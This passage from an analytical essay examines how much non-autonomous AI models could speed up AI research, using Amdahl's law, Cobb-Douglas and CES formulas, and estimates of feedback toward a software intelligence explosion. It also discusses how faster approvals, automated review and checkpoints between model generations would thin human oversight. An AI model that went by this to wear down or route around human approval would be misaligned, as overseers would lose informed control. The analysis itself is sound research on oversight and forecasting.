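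Under the economic assumptions that Kwa used for Anthropic's code, more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. Making 70% of the work ten times as fast then gives a speedup of 10^0.7, or about 5.0, instead of 2.7. The speedup also has no upper limit, because people can always do more of the accelerated work. However, the overhead of a non-autonomous model reduces the speedup more in this case, because every additional request needs its own prompting and checking. With h = 0.1 as before, the accelerated work is effectively about four times as fast instead of ten, and the speedup falls from 5.0 to 2.7.

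Anthropic's records give some evidence that this kind of shift happens. Kwa points out that if coding took half of researchers' time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Researchers would have no reason to write code that the rest of their work could not keep up with. But Anthropic reported an eightfold increase. An almost strict bottleneck would also be hard to reconcile with that increase, because AI would have to make coding over a hundred times as fast while researchers spent under 4% of their time on it.

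The conclusion depends on the extra code being useful. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Nate Rush, who disagrees with Kwa about the size of the effect, suggests that the real increase might be nearer to 2.5 times after discounting verbose code and code of very low value. That is only slightly above the limit of two, so it would be little evidence against a strict bottleneck.

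METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began using an agent to build personal apps that would once have taken months. The time saved looks enormous, but Cunningham and Whitfill note that the apps probably weren't worth much, since the researcher had built almost none before. Kwa says people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

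None of this requires an agent in principle, though the evidence comes from people using agents. A researcher with a chat window can also write more code and fewer documents. But a rule that a person must approve every experiment deliberately creates a strict bottleneck. Ten times as many experiments then need ten times as many approvals, and no other work can replace them. Researchers could ease the bottleneck only by making each experiment larger or each approval quicker.

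### Skipping steps and making better decisions

People can also stop doing some of the slow steps. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That isn't much of a reason to drop human review, but Claude's review could let people spend less time on minor changes.

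An automatic reviewer doesn't need autonomy. A fixed program can send each change to a model and block the change if the model detects a serious problem. This reduces the human share of the work without letting the model choose what to do next. However, people no longer see every step, and one reason for withholding autonomy was to make sure they did.

A more basic problem is that the law counts only time saved on work people would have done anyway, so it leaves out the gains from better decisions. If a model's advice lets researchers reach the same finding with two experiments instead of three, they save all the time the third would have taken, including the steps that AI can't speed up. Their research goes 1.5 times as fast even if every remaining step takes as long as before. Multiplying this by the speedup of 2.1 from the first example with overhead gives 3.2, more than the 2.5 that an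 instant AI could achieve by saving time alone.

The AI 2027 team used a similar argument against Amdahl's law. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, choosing much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress. Newman answered that choosing experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can carry them out, and that good choices can't make up for every other bottleneck. Lifland replied that this skill transfers well between areas and might not lag far behind. A non-autonomous model, such as a Scientist AI, could help researchers choose experiments.

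Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI that only codes would speed up research about fivefold. They assume that coding becomes about a hundred times as fast, but under Amdahl's law this would give a fivefold speedup only if coding took 81% of the time. They therefore also assume that people reorganise the research by running smaller experiments, checking code more carefully before each run, stopping failing runs early and letting one team at a time use most of the chips. They guess that each change contributes a factor of between 1.2 and 3. A non-autonomous model could help design smaller experiments and find bugs before runs, but a person or a fixed program would have to watch the runs and quickly start the next one, so such a model would probably not give the full fivefold speedup.

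### Directing more work and checking it

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never learned to choose good research directions. In its view, most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while ideas as important as the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) come years apart. If setting directions is less than 10% of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research than before.

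Amdahl's law supports this argument under its assumptions. If people keep 5% of the original work, the speedup could approach 20 times. But the single-digit share is an assumption, and the argument is about agents that do everything else by themselves. If a person also had to pass work to a non-autonomous model and back, with the same overhead of 0.1, the limit would be about 6.7 times.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how much AI work one person can direct. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have been done otherwise, so much of the four years is time that no one would have spent, and the gain was probably worth less than four years of a person's work.

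Anthropic warns that human code review, already a bottleneck at the company, could hold back AI development as a whole if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. For example, if a team used to spend four hours of a 40-hour week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much code to the same standard would take 32 hours, leaving eight for everything else. The team would have to write less code, review it less carefully or let AI do more of the reviewing.

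A non-autonomous model has the same problem, because code copied from a chat window takes as long to read as code written by an agent. Copying code by hand is slower, so less of it would arrive, which would make careful review easier but give up part of the speedup. Ideas also pile up. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

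## Research judgement or computing power as the scarce input

Testing an idea takes researchers' time and chips to run experiments, and a company can be short of either. Anthropic's backlog of ideas doesn't show which one it lacks. If researchers' time is scarce, a model that saves some of it speeds up AI progress a great deal. If chips are scarce, faster researchers mostly create a longer queue for them, and a model has to help researchers learn more from each experiment to speed up progress much.

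### Two formulas for combining labour and compute

Economists who model software progress usually give it two inputs, research labour (L) and experiment compute (E). Set both to 1 at their present level. The simpler of the two usual formulas is called Cobb-Douglas:

software pace = L^a × E^b

A 1% increase in labour raises the pace by about *a*%, however much labour the company already has. Adding labour therefore always raises the pace, but only slightly if *a* is small. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

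The other formula is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

software pace = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here w is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps output. At exactly 1, CES becomes Cobb-Douglas.

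The table gives the software pace for three labour uplifts, with equal weights and no extra compute.

| Labour uplift | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.0 |

A tenfold uplift in labour makes research more than four times as fast if labour can easily replace compute, but less than twice as fast if it can't. In the last column, the pace can at most double, even with unlimited labour.

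The elasticity matters far more for a company with vast numbers of automated researchers than for one whose staff work three times as fast. The hypothetical examples of non-autonomous use under Amdahl's law gave labour uplifts of about 2 to 7. In that range, limited compute slows progress at any of these elasticities but doesn't stop it.

### From faster work to faster progress

In April 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research used a Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Combined with the guess that two thirds of AI progress comes from software, the formula implied that a fourfold labour uplift would raise the overall pace to about 1.75 times normal.

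The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that staff working X times as fast with X times the compute would make progress X times as fast. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, since a CES ceiling might matter beyond that. The formula measures labour by how fast people work. Adding the same number of hours by hiring more staff would help much less than speeding up existing staff, because the new staff would have to work in parallel.

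Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic's uplift was really 4 and guessed 1.55. The same formula then gives an overall pace only 1.18 times normal.

Anthropic converts uplift into progress much more cautiously than Greenblatt does. It estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be 40 if the observed figure was the 4 from its staff survey. Greenblatt's formula would turn a 40-fold uplift into more than five times the overall pace, although 40 is outside the range where Greenblatt trusts it. A compute bottleneck could explain the difference, since a CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of about 0.6 gives a doubling at 40. Greenblatt suggests instead that the survey mostly captured a general impression and that its numbers don't correspond to any definite kind of uplift.

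Spending offers a rough check on the exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A labour exponent of one third would lower Greenblatt's 1.75 to about 1.4. But AI companies growing this fast may not be close to minimising their costs.

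### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how far the ratio of research compute to staff rose as chips became cheaper relative to researchers.

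The first version of the analysis estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which would make them easy substitutes. A second version estimated −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible under the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions differ in what they assume a company gets when it buys research compute. In the first, it gets calculations. These became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. In the second, it gets experiments close in size to its largest models. If calculations become ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at a tenth of that size costs ten times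 as much as before. So the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which is how buyers behave when they can't do without an input.

Whitfill and Wu warn that it isn't obvious which version is right and that the data are unreliable. The weakest figure is research compute. They assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this means assuming the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but any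 change in it over the years could distort both.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as equally skilled. Their estimates therefore concern the effect of a company having more researchers, and provide little evidence about the effect of better advice.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies run their own experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much progress each one made. That would be expensive, so it could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

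The survey is probably too imprecise to settle the matter. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises the pace by a factor of 1.46 if the elasticity is 2, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.33 if it is 0.5. Few managers could tell these apart. A tenfold increase would make the differences clear, but hardly anyone has seen a team grow tenfold with the same chips. Varying AI labour looks more promising, because a company can multiply it by ten.

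Such a trial would have to count the chips that run the AI separately from those used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI labour on that scale could start to compete with experiments for chips. A model that only answers questions would probably use fewer chips than agents that run overnight.

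### Reasons to doubt a hard compute limit

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the objection that compute will stop AI from speeding up its own development. The precise form of the objection uses elasticities of substitution from other industries. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital. In a CES formula with equal weights, this would cap software progress at about six times its present pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Other economic estimates imply caps from 2 to about 100 times the present pace.

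Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. Economists estimate these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and a company full of automated researchers would be far outside that range. The estimates also cover adding workers but not making them cleverer. AI researchers can try an idea on a small model first, or stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless, and a washing machine factory has no equivalent of either.

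In AI research specifically, the supply of experiments also grows when algorithms improve, even if nobody buys more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them, because companies use the savings to train larger models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

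This is a good argument against the need for near-frontier experiments, but a weaker one against the need for compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that past software gains came while computing power was growing rapidly. Some apparent software gains may have been possible only because of the extra chips.

Whether research judgement or computing power is the scarce input depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* separates advances that depend on large amounts of compute from those that don't. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common today, so a researcher testing it on a small model would have reached the right conclusion. Other methods would have failed the same test. Training on human feedback, for example,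 works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, according to one of the researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale.

Most of Forethought's five interviewees thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. They were imagining a company with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times its present research labour. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. The interviewees' estimate of 2 to 20 times the normal pace of AI progress fits a Cobb-Douglas formula with a labour exponent between about 0.13 and 0.5, if software accounts for two thirds of progress. Greenblatt's exponent is higher, at 0.55,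 but the scenario goes far beyond the range for which Greenblatt proposed it.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't seriously limit progress until AI has multiplied research labour many thousands of times, though it might do so much sooner. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, be equivalent to having 100,000 times more training compute.

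A non-autonomous model would add far less labour than that, so the bottleneck would be mild. It could also ease the bottleneck by helping researchers design smaller experiments and find bugs before a run starts.

### Research taste as a substitute for chips

The post *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much general insight they get from each, and how well they choose what to explore. Faster coding mainly increases the number of experiments, while research taste improves the other two factors.

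Suppose one experiment in ten leads to a useful improvement. If better judgement raises this to two in ten, the company finds twice as many improvements with the same people and chips. Without better judgement, it would have to run twice as many experiments, which would take twice the compute and twice the labour. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace in both formulas (with a and b adding up to 1), whatever the elasticity. Better judgement therefore avoids the compute bottleneck that limits the gains from faster work. Doubling the software pace by saving time alone takes a labour uplift of about 3.5 under Greenblatt's exponents. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the pace would approach double but never reach it, however much labour was added.

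This matters most for a model that only advises, because choosing an experiment takes few exchanges with it. Good research judgement saves the most compute on long experiments that use a lot of it, and an hour spent consulting a model hardly delays those. Autonomy saves the most time on short experiments that need little compute.

To speed up research, the advice has to be better than what the researchers would have chosen anyway, and Anthropic's models rarely improve on a choice that was already strong. An adviser also needs to know what the company has tried. Much of that is unpublished and some was never written down, so somebody has to collect it and keep it up to date. An agent that ran the experiments would already have many of the results.

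Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much research would gain from choosing experiments better. One thought that many researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value. If so, picking more of those could speed up research a lot. Another suggestion was that a model could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

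Current forecasts give research taste a central role. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, treats taste as a separate skill from coding. It calculates how many experiments a company gets through from coding labour and experiment compute, using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function with an elasticity slightly below 1. It then multiplies the result by the company's research taste. As coding gets faster, further speedups help less because compute runs short, but gains in taste keep their full effect. In the fastest scenarios, improvements in taste are usually enough by themselves to keep progress accelerating.

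In the model, a researcher with median taste has a value of 1 and one with the very best taste has a value of about 3.7. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised the second figure to 4 because of a forthcoming test of AI models' taste. At that value, a company that chose all its experiments with median taste could make software progress four times as fast by choosing them as well as a top researcher would. On Greenblatt's split between software and training compute, its overall progress would be three times as fast. Davidson reports a larger guess for skill in general. Eight AI researchers, asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, gave a median answer of six times.

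Real companies would gain less from advice at that level, because they presumably already let their best researchers choose the most expensive experiments. The figures are also mostly guesses, as the AI Futures Project says of many of its model's parameters. They still show why the effect could be large. A model with a top researcher's judgement could advise every team at once, while the researcher can attend only a limited number of meetings.

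If a model's research judgement became much better than any person's, researchers would gain the most by following its advice even when they disagreed with it. They would still approve every experiment, but they would have less reason to refuse one and might not understand why the model had recommended it. A company that insisted on understanding each recommendation would keep more control but lose some speed.

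### Lambert's case for slower progress

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to make research easier without setting off a rapid takeoff. In *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 response to AI 2027, Lambert argued that progress had depended too much on growing compute for AI to sustain it by itself. Lambert wrote that every leading company was short of chips, would use most of those it had for fairly reliable improvements to its next model, and was unlikely to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of them freely.

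Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) adds that the work is hard to organise. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. In Lambert's view, the final bottleneck is the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. Their managers also compete for chips, and better models won't end that competition.

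Lambert also thinks that the parts of research that AI can automate are too narrow. An agent can work on lowering a single error score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and improving one often damages another. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, is in the last 1–3% of performance. Some improvements are also unexpected. While building a family of models called Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics.

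Lambert predicted in 2025 that there would be no obvious acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, which counts against that prediction. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which Lambert expected AI to get better at fastest, so it is weaker evidence about messier work.

Some of these limits would hardly affect a model that only advises. Nobody has to invent 300 tasks a day for it, and people would be allocating the chips anyway. The argument about complexity is more serious. If models can optimise a single score but can't judge how dozens of changes will work together, their advice will save researchers time without improving the choice of large experiments, and the shortage of compute will offset much of the gain. If models learn to make such judgements, researchers could simply ask for them, and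 the intuition now held by a few people would be less scarce.

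## Whether a faster pace would feed on itself

Greenblatt's formula gives a one-time speedup from AI of a given ability. For a software intelligence explosion, the faster progress must also produce models that speed up research even more, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Better software against harder ideas

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this race with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with one AI that runs on a fixed stock of chips and can do everything a human AI researcher does. It writes one research paper a month. The papers make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies of the AI.

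Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months the chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. But the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, or three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs need four and a half months to write. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of AIs only doubles.

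Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. If every later doubling followed this pattern, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start. In reality progress would hit some limit first.

The parameter r measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles.

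| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | r | Months for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2 times | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

Outside the toy model, software can also improve by making each AI more capable. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

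### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing past software progress with the growth in human research effort. Davidson and Thomas Houlden do this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with programs that recognise images, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust this figure:

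- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting.
- They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear each time they get much larger computers.
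- They lower it to 1.2 because people will have used up more of the good ideas by the time AI takes over.

The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting figure, and the downward ones more than cancel that increase. Most of these adjustments depend heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

Other estimates of r also fall around 1. Eth and Davidson suggest 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, based on how much less computing power it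 takes to get the same work out of an AI.

Forethought's r describes a feedback loop in which AI has replaced people entirely. Davidson and Houlden even assume no pauses for people to understand new developments or check that they are safe. An r above 1 is therefore not evidence that progress would accelerate if people were still involved.

### The size of the initial jump

Davidson and Houlden use the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. They assume this initially makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. In their simulations, AI then has roughly a 60% chance of making at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of making at least ten.

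The initial jump accounts for much of these results. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speedup would achieve that in a year, and under their assumptions the initial jump has a 60% chance of being at least that large. The feedback speeds up some simulated runs and diminishing returns slow down others, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel out. The feedback matters more for very abrupt progress. The initial jump alone would give about a 21% chance of three years of progress in four months, but the simulations give about 40%.

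Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which full automation cuts the time software takes to double from about six months to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. After about fourteen months, doublings again take around six months, but by then software is about 64 times better, compared with about five times at the old pace. A government that planned only for an explosion could be badly unprepared for this.

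AI that only advises could also cause a burst of this kind, though probably a smaller one. Its size depends on how much work the AI saves at the start, and it can happen even if the next models don't save more.

### The slower loops through chips

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely each of three feedback loops is to sustain acceleration by itself, if AI does all the work and nobody deliberately slows progress. The times below are from Chan and colleagues.

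| Loop | What AI improves | r | Chance of acceleration | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 1 | 50% | Almost none for some changes; three months or more if a long training run is needed |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | Usually years |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to build factories | Robustly above 1 | 80% | Usually years |

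The loops also reinforce one another. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two combined and 90% for all three. The chip loops are more likely to accelerate but slower to start, so they matter less for progress over the next few months.

A non-autonomous model could help with chip technology much as it does with software, by answering engineers' questions or proposing chip layouts. It would help much less with chip production, because that feedback loop depends on machines replacing people in physical work.

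*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a wider economy in which growth also pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, leads to unlimited growth within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. A company that withheld autonomy from its AI would be deliberately slowing that spread.

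### A limit when people stay necessary

If some steps always need a person, Amdahl's law limits the labour uplift to 1 divided by the human share, even when AI does everything else instantly. Combining this with Greenblatt's labour exponent gives a limit on software progress:

software pace ≤ (1 / human share)^0.55

This calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Greenblatt. It assumes experiment compute stays at its present level. The last column uses Greenblatt's guess that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress.

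| Human share | Highest labour uplift | Highest software pace | Highest overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

Doubling the pace of software progress requires a human share below about 28%, and doubling the overall pace requires one below about 19%. For a non-autonomous model, the human share has to include the time people spend passing work to the model and back. The threshold for doubling software progress falls to 10% if the exponent is 0.3 and rises to 37% if it is 0.7, the other values that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible.

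Better judgement could raise the limit. If a model's advice doubled the number of useful results from the same experiments, the highest software pace at a human share of 30% would rise from 1.9 to 3.9.

Researchers could also do more of the work that AI speeds up. Tadepalli's model allows for this by letting more of some research tasks partly make up for less of others. Under Tadepalli's main estimate of how well one task can replace another, a human share of 30% would allow up to 22 times as much research, instead of 3.3 times. Applying Greenblatt's exponent gives a software pace of about 5.5. But if a person has to approve every experiment, the limit of 3.3 times is closer to the truth.

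At either limit, a fixed human share of the work allows a large one-time speedup but not continued acceleration. Once AI does its part almost instantly, making it faster saves hardly any more time, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. With the same people and chips, progress would start to slow.

The main exception is again judgement, because each new model might choose better experiments than the last. That could keep raising the pace for a while without reducing the human share. But if one experiment in ten now gives a useful result, better choices can increase the number of useful results at most tenfold. Any further gain would have to come from more valuable results.

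Without such gains, each further doubling of the software pace under the first limit requires people to do less than a third as much of the work as before. Of an original 40-hour week, they could keep about 11 hours for the first doubling, three for the second and less than one for the third.

### Whether the human share can shrink without autonomy

According to Tadepalli, an explosion requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Tadepalli doesn't assume that AI ever takes over research completely. If AI only gets more work from each chip, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more of them.

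To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Each time this length doubles, AI can do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, the human share shrinks more than fast enough for an explosion. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, with an estimated r of only 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion.

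These estimates probably don't apply to non-autonomous models. Tadepalli counts a task as automated when AI can do it from start to finish. Withholding autonomy leaves people with some work that AI could do, such as deciding what to run next, even as models improve. If that work never falls below some fixed share of the research, Tadepalli's first condition eventually fails, and there is no explosion however efficient the AI becomes.

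Companies could still reduce this reserved work. A researcher could approve a plan for fifty experiments at once and have a fixed program run them, stop those that fail a prewritten test, and report the results. Approval time would then grow with the number of plans instead of the number of experiments. This works best when people can say in advance what counts as success. If an experiment gives a surprising result, the work has to wait for a person, or the model has to choose the next step, which would make it an agent.

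Faster approvals would also help, but would weaken oversight. Suppose a researcher runs five experiments a week and spends two hours deciding on each. If the researcher still spends ten hours a week deciding, running ten times as many experiments leaves 12 minutes for each decision, and running a hundred times as many leaves just over a minute. The researcher would still formally approve every experiment, but would understand much less about each one.

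The human share of the work can probably shrink a good deal without AI acting autonomously, perhaps enough to double the pace of software progress. It is much harder to see how that share could keep shrinking while people still made informed decisions.

Even with agents, the feedback may not yet be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that continued acceleration would require each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been only about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. This estimate is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The gain from models that only advise is probably smaller.

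### Checkpoints between generations

People might instead only have to approve each new model before it helps build the next one. Their work would then depend on the number of models, not the amount of research, so their share of the work would shrink as AI did more research between approvals. People would still make the largest decisions, but AI would have autonomy, because it would run the research between approvals.

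*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much such checkpoints could limit the feedback loop. It focuses on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. In an older toy model that Ord describes, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed becomes infinite. This is possible only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a month because people have to check the new model, there can be at most twelve rounds a year, and the speed stays finite.

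Progress could be extremely fast even with a fixed month between models. If each new model doubled the AI's ability, twelve rounds would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. The improvement per round could also grow, so progress could keep accelerating. A checkpoint would therefore have to limit the size of each improvement as well as the time between models.

Training runs also take time, but AI can shorten them. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train models with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. People's reading and thinking time is much harder to shorten in this way.

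### Limits on parallel work

Regardless of human approval, research could also stop accelerating because there may be a limit to how much extra researchers can speed it up. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that most models of an explosion overestimate what extra researchers can achieve. Two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one, whereas a second factory can double the output of goods. The usual models allow for some duplication but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in the next ten minutes.

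In AI research, many calculations have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten that wait. AI researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Better tools can help with this, but somebody has to develop them.

The outcome then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, an explosion can happen as in the usual models. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion comes later. If they fall far enough behind, automation speeds up progress, but the pace doesn't keep rising. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case is most likely. One possible test would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

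These limits would probably matter less for models that only advise, since a few thousand researchers could not use the advice of a million copies anyway. Trammell also notes that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. A model can share better judgement just by answering questions. But if every team at a company consulted the same model about which experiments to run, its biases could lead them all to overlook the same good idea.

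## Tests of research ideas proposed by AI

If every team at a company consults the same model, the quality of its ideas matters a lot. Proposing ideas is also the use least limited by a model's lack of autonomy, because the model only has to write a proposal and people decide whether to try it. Several studies have tested such proposals, and AI ideas have done better when experts only read them than when somebody carried them out.

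### How AI ideas look on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large blinded comparison of research ideas from AI and from experts. The researchers paid 49 language-technology experts to write one idea each about new ways to prompt language models. They also used a program that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look up papers on the same topics, generate 4,000 short ideas per topic and rank the most promising. A model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

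The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, were too close to show a difference. When one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand instead of using the model's ranking, the overall score for AI ideas rose to 5.34. This is an early sign that AI proposals and human selection can work well together.

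The experts did not submit their best ideas, though. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Asking the model for more ideas didn't help much, because only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct.

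### What happened when researchers tried them

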